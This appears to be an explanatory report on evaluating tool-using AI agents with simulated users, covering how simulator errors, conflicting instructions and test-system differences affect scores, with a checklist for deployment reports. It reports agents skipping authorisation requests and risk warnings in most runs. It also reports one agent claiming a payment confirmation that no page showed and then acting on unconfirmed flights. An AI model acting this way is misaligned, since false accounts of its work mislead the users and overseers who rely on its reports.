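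Across 11 models running in Claude Code, the average pass rate was 47.4% when agents worked alone and 46.8% when they worked with the user. Yet 17.9% of matched trials changed from failure to success, and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Kimi K3's pass rate rose 8.9 points with the user, while Hy3's fell 7.9. Some results would have changed even if the agents had repeated the tasks under identical conditions, so the user didn't cause every change. Still, a company that compared only the averages could miss a coworker who helps with some tasks and harms others.

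The agents followed a series of changing requests in 98.8% of the relevant scenarios, but dealt properly with conflicting instructions in only 29.3%. A coworker could therefore do damage by contradicting an earlier instruction, on purpose or through forgetfulness. Even when a run with a user passed the final check, the agent had broken at least one rule of good collaboration, such as asking for authorisation or warning about a risk, in 91.0% of cases.

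RealCLI covers only the agent's row of the two-by-two table. No people did the tasks, so the results can't show whether the same contradictions would have confused a competent person.

### When the simulated person is at fault

In a test with simulated people, the simulator's mistakes can lower the agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Across 375 tasks, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. That 15-point spread is as large as the effect of bad inputs in the warehouse example, but chance may explain part of it because each task ran only once with each simulated customer.

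The simulated customers' errors sometimes hurt the agent and sometimes helped it. When customers abandoned their assigned goal, the agent's pass rate fell by about 51 points on average. More often, they volunteered information before the agent asked for it, which saved the agent some work but barely changed its score. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the customer broke its instructions in some way.

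*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) shows how such errors happen. In this joint test, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each agent, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and graded the results.

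In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to behave like the assistant. In one of them, the agent reported that it had arranged a meeting and emailed the notes, and the simulated user then offered to find the notes and arrange the meeting. These conversations generally recovered after a few turns, and the role change did not seem to affect the scores.

Invented facts were more harmful. In a flight-booking task, an agent said it had paid but couldn't find the reservation, and asked the user for the details. The simulated user made up a confirmation number, flights and a price, and the agent carried on using them. In another run, the simulated user said it would book the flight itself and ended the conversation. A grader who checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight would count both runs as agent failures.

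Yet in a different run of the same task, the agent was clearly at fault. It claimed to see a message confirming the payment, although no page it had opened showed one. It then added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. All three runs could end without a valid booking, and a grader would need the trace to tell who was at fault.

The two institutes also got different results on the same scenarios. On the six scenarios Singapore designed, one agent met every requirement in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system but only 35.0% in Korea's. A company should therefore run all four cells of its experiment in the same system.

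Baek and colleagues' scoring rule is worth copying. They marked a safety requirement "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step it concerned, and reported how often this happened, which ranged from zero to 19.1% depending on the agent, the scenarios and the test system. Under this rule, a warehouse agent that crashes before it reads the stock table would get no credit for resisting a false count.

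Simulated users can be reliable when they have detailed instructions. Reviewers of *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a customer-service test, found user errors serious enough to prevent success in only four of 194 conversations. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), four of 312 simulated replies were wrong. Baek and colleagues found that the simulated user invented fewer facts after they gave it more information about each scenario.

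Even so, someone should check the simulator separately from the agent. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, looks for user errors that could spoil a run, because an agent may otherwise fail "through no fault of its own". In RealCLI, the judge compares every message from the simulated user with the script. If the user approves a method that the script doesn't mention and this causes the agent to fail, the judge attributes the failure to the simulator. The audit found no harmful deviation in 98.0% of the runs it covered.

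However, following a script doesn't make a simulated person realistic. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks that their agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer. With real Americans, it succeeded in 30.8% of them. Some improvement was likely anyway, because tasks chosen for extremely bad results tend to go better the next time. But on tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five attempts (60%) with the simulated customer, its success rate with real people was 39.0%. A company that wants to know how its staff affect an agent has to include real inputs from them in its evaluation.

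### What a deployment report should state

Before a report on an agent in use blames either the agent or the staff, it should state:

- the number of tasks and the failure rate in each of the four cells, with margins of error and one definition of failure throughout;
- how the company assigned the tasks, and which ones staff withdrew or reassigned;
- who verified the inputs, what share they found to be wrong, and how many planted errors they missed;
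- what the agent and the person could each look up, which checks the agent's instructions required, and whether it ran them;
- which versions of the model, its software and its instructions the trial used;
- how many tasks ended before a bad input could have made a difference;
- which parts a simulated person or an automated judge played, and how often human reviewers found them wrong;
- what separate evidence of intent exists, if any.

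With 400 tasks in each cell, the warehouse could report that the inputs the agent received raised its failure rate from 8% to 23%, and that a competent person handled them better. With only 90 tasks in each cell, it should leave out the comparison with the person. It could not report that the clerk had sabotaged the agent in either case, because the experiment did not test for sabotage.
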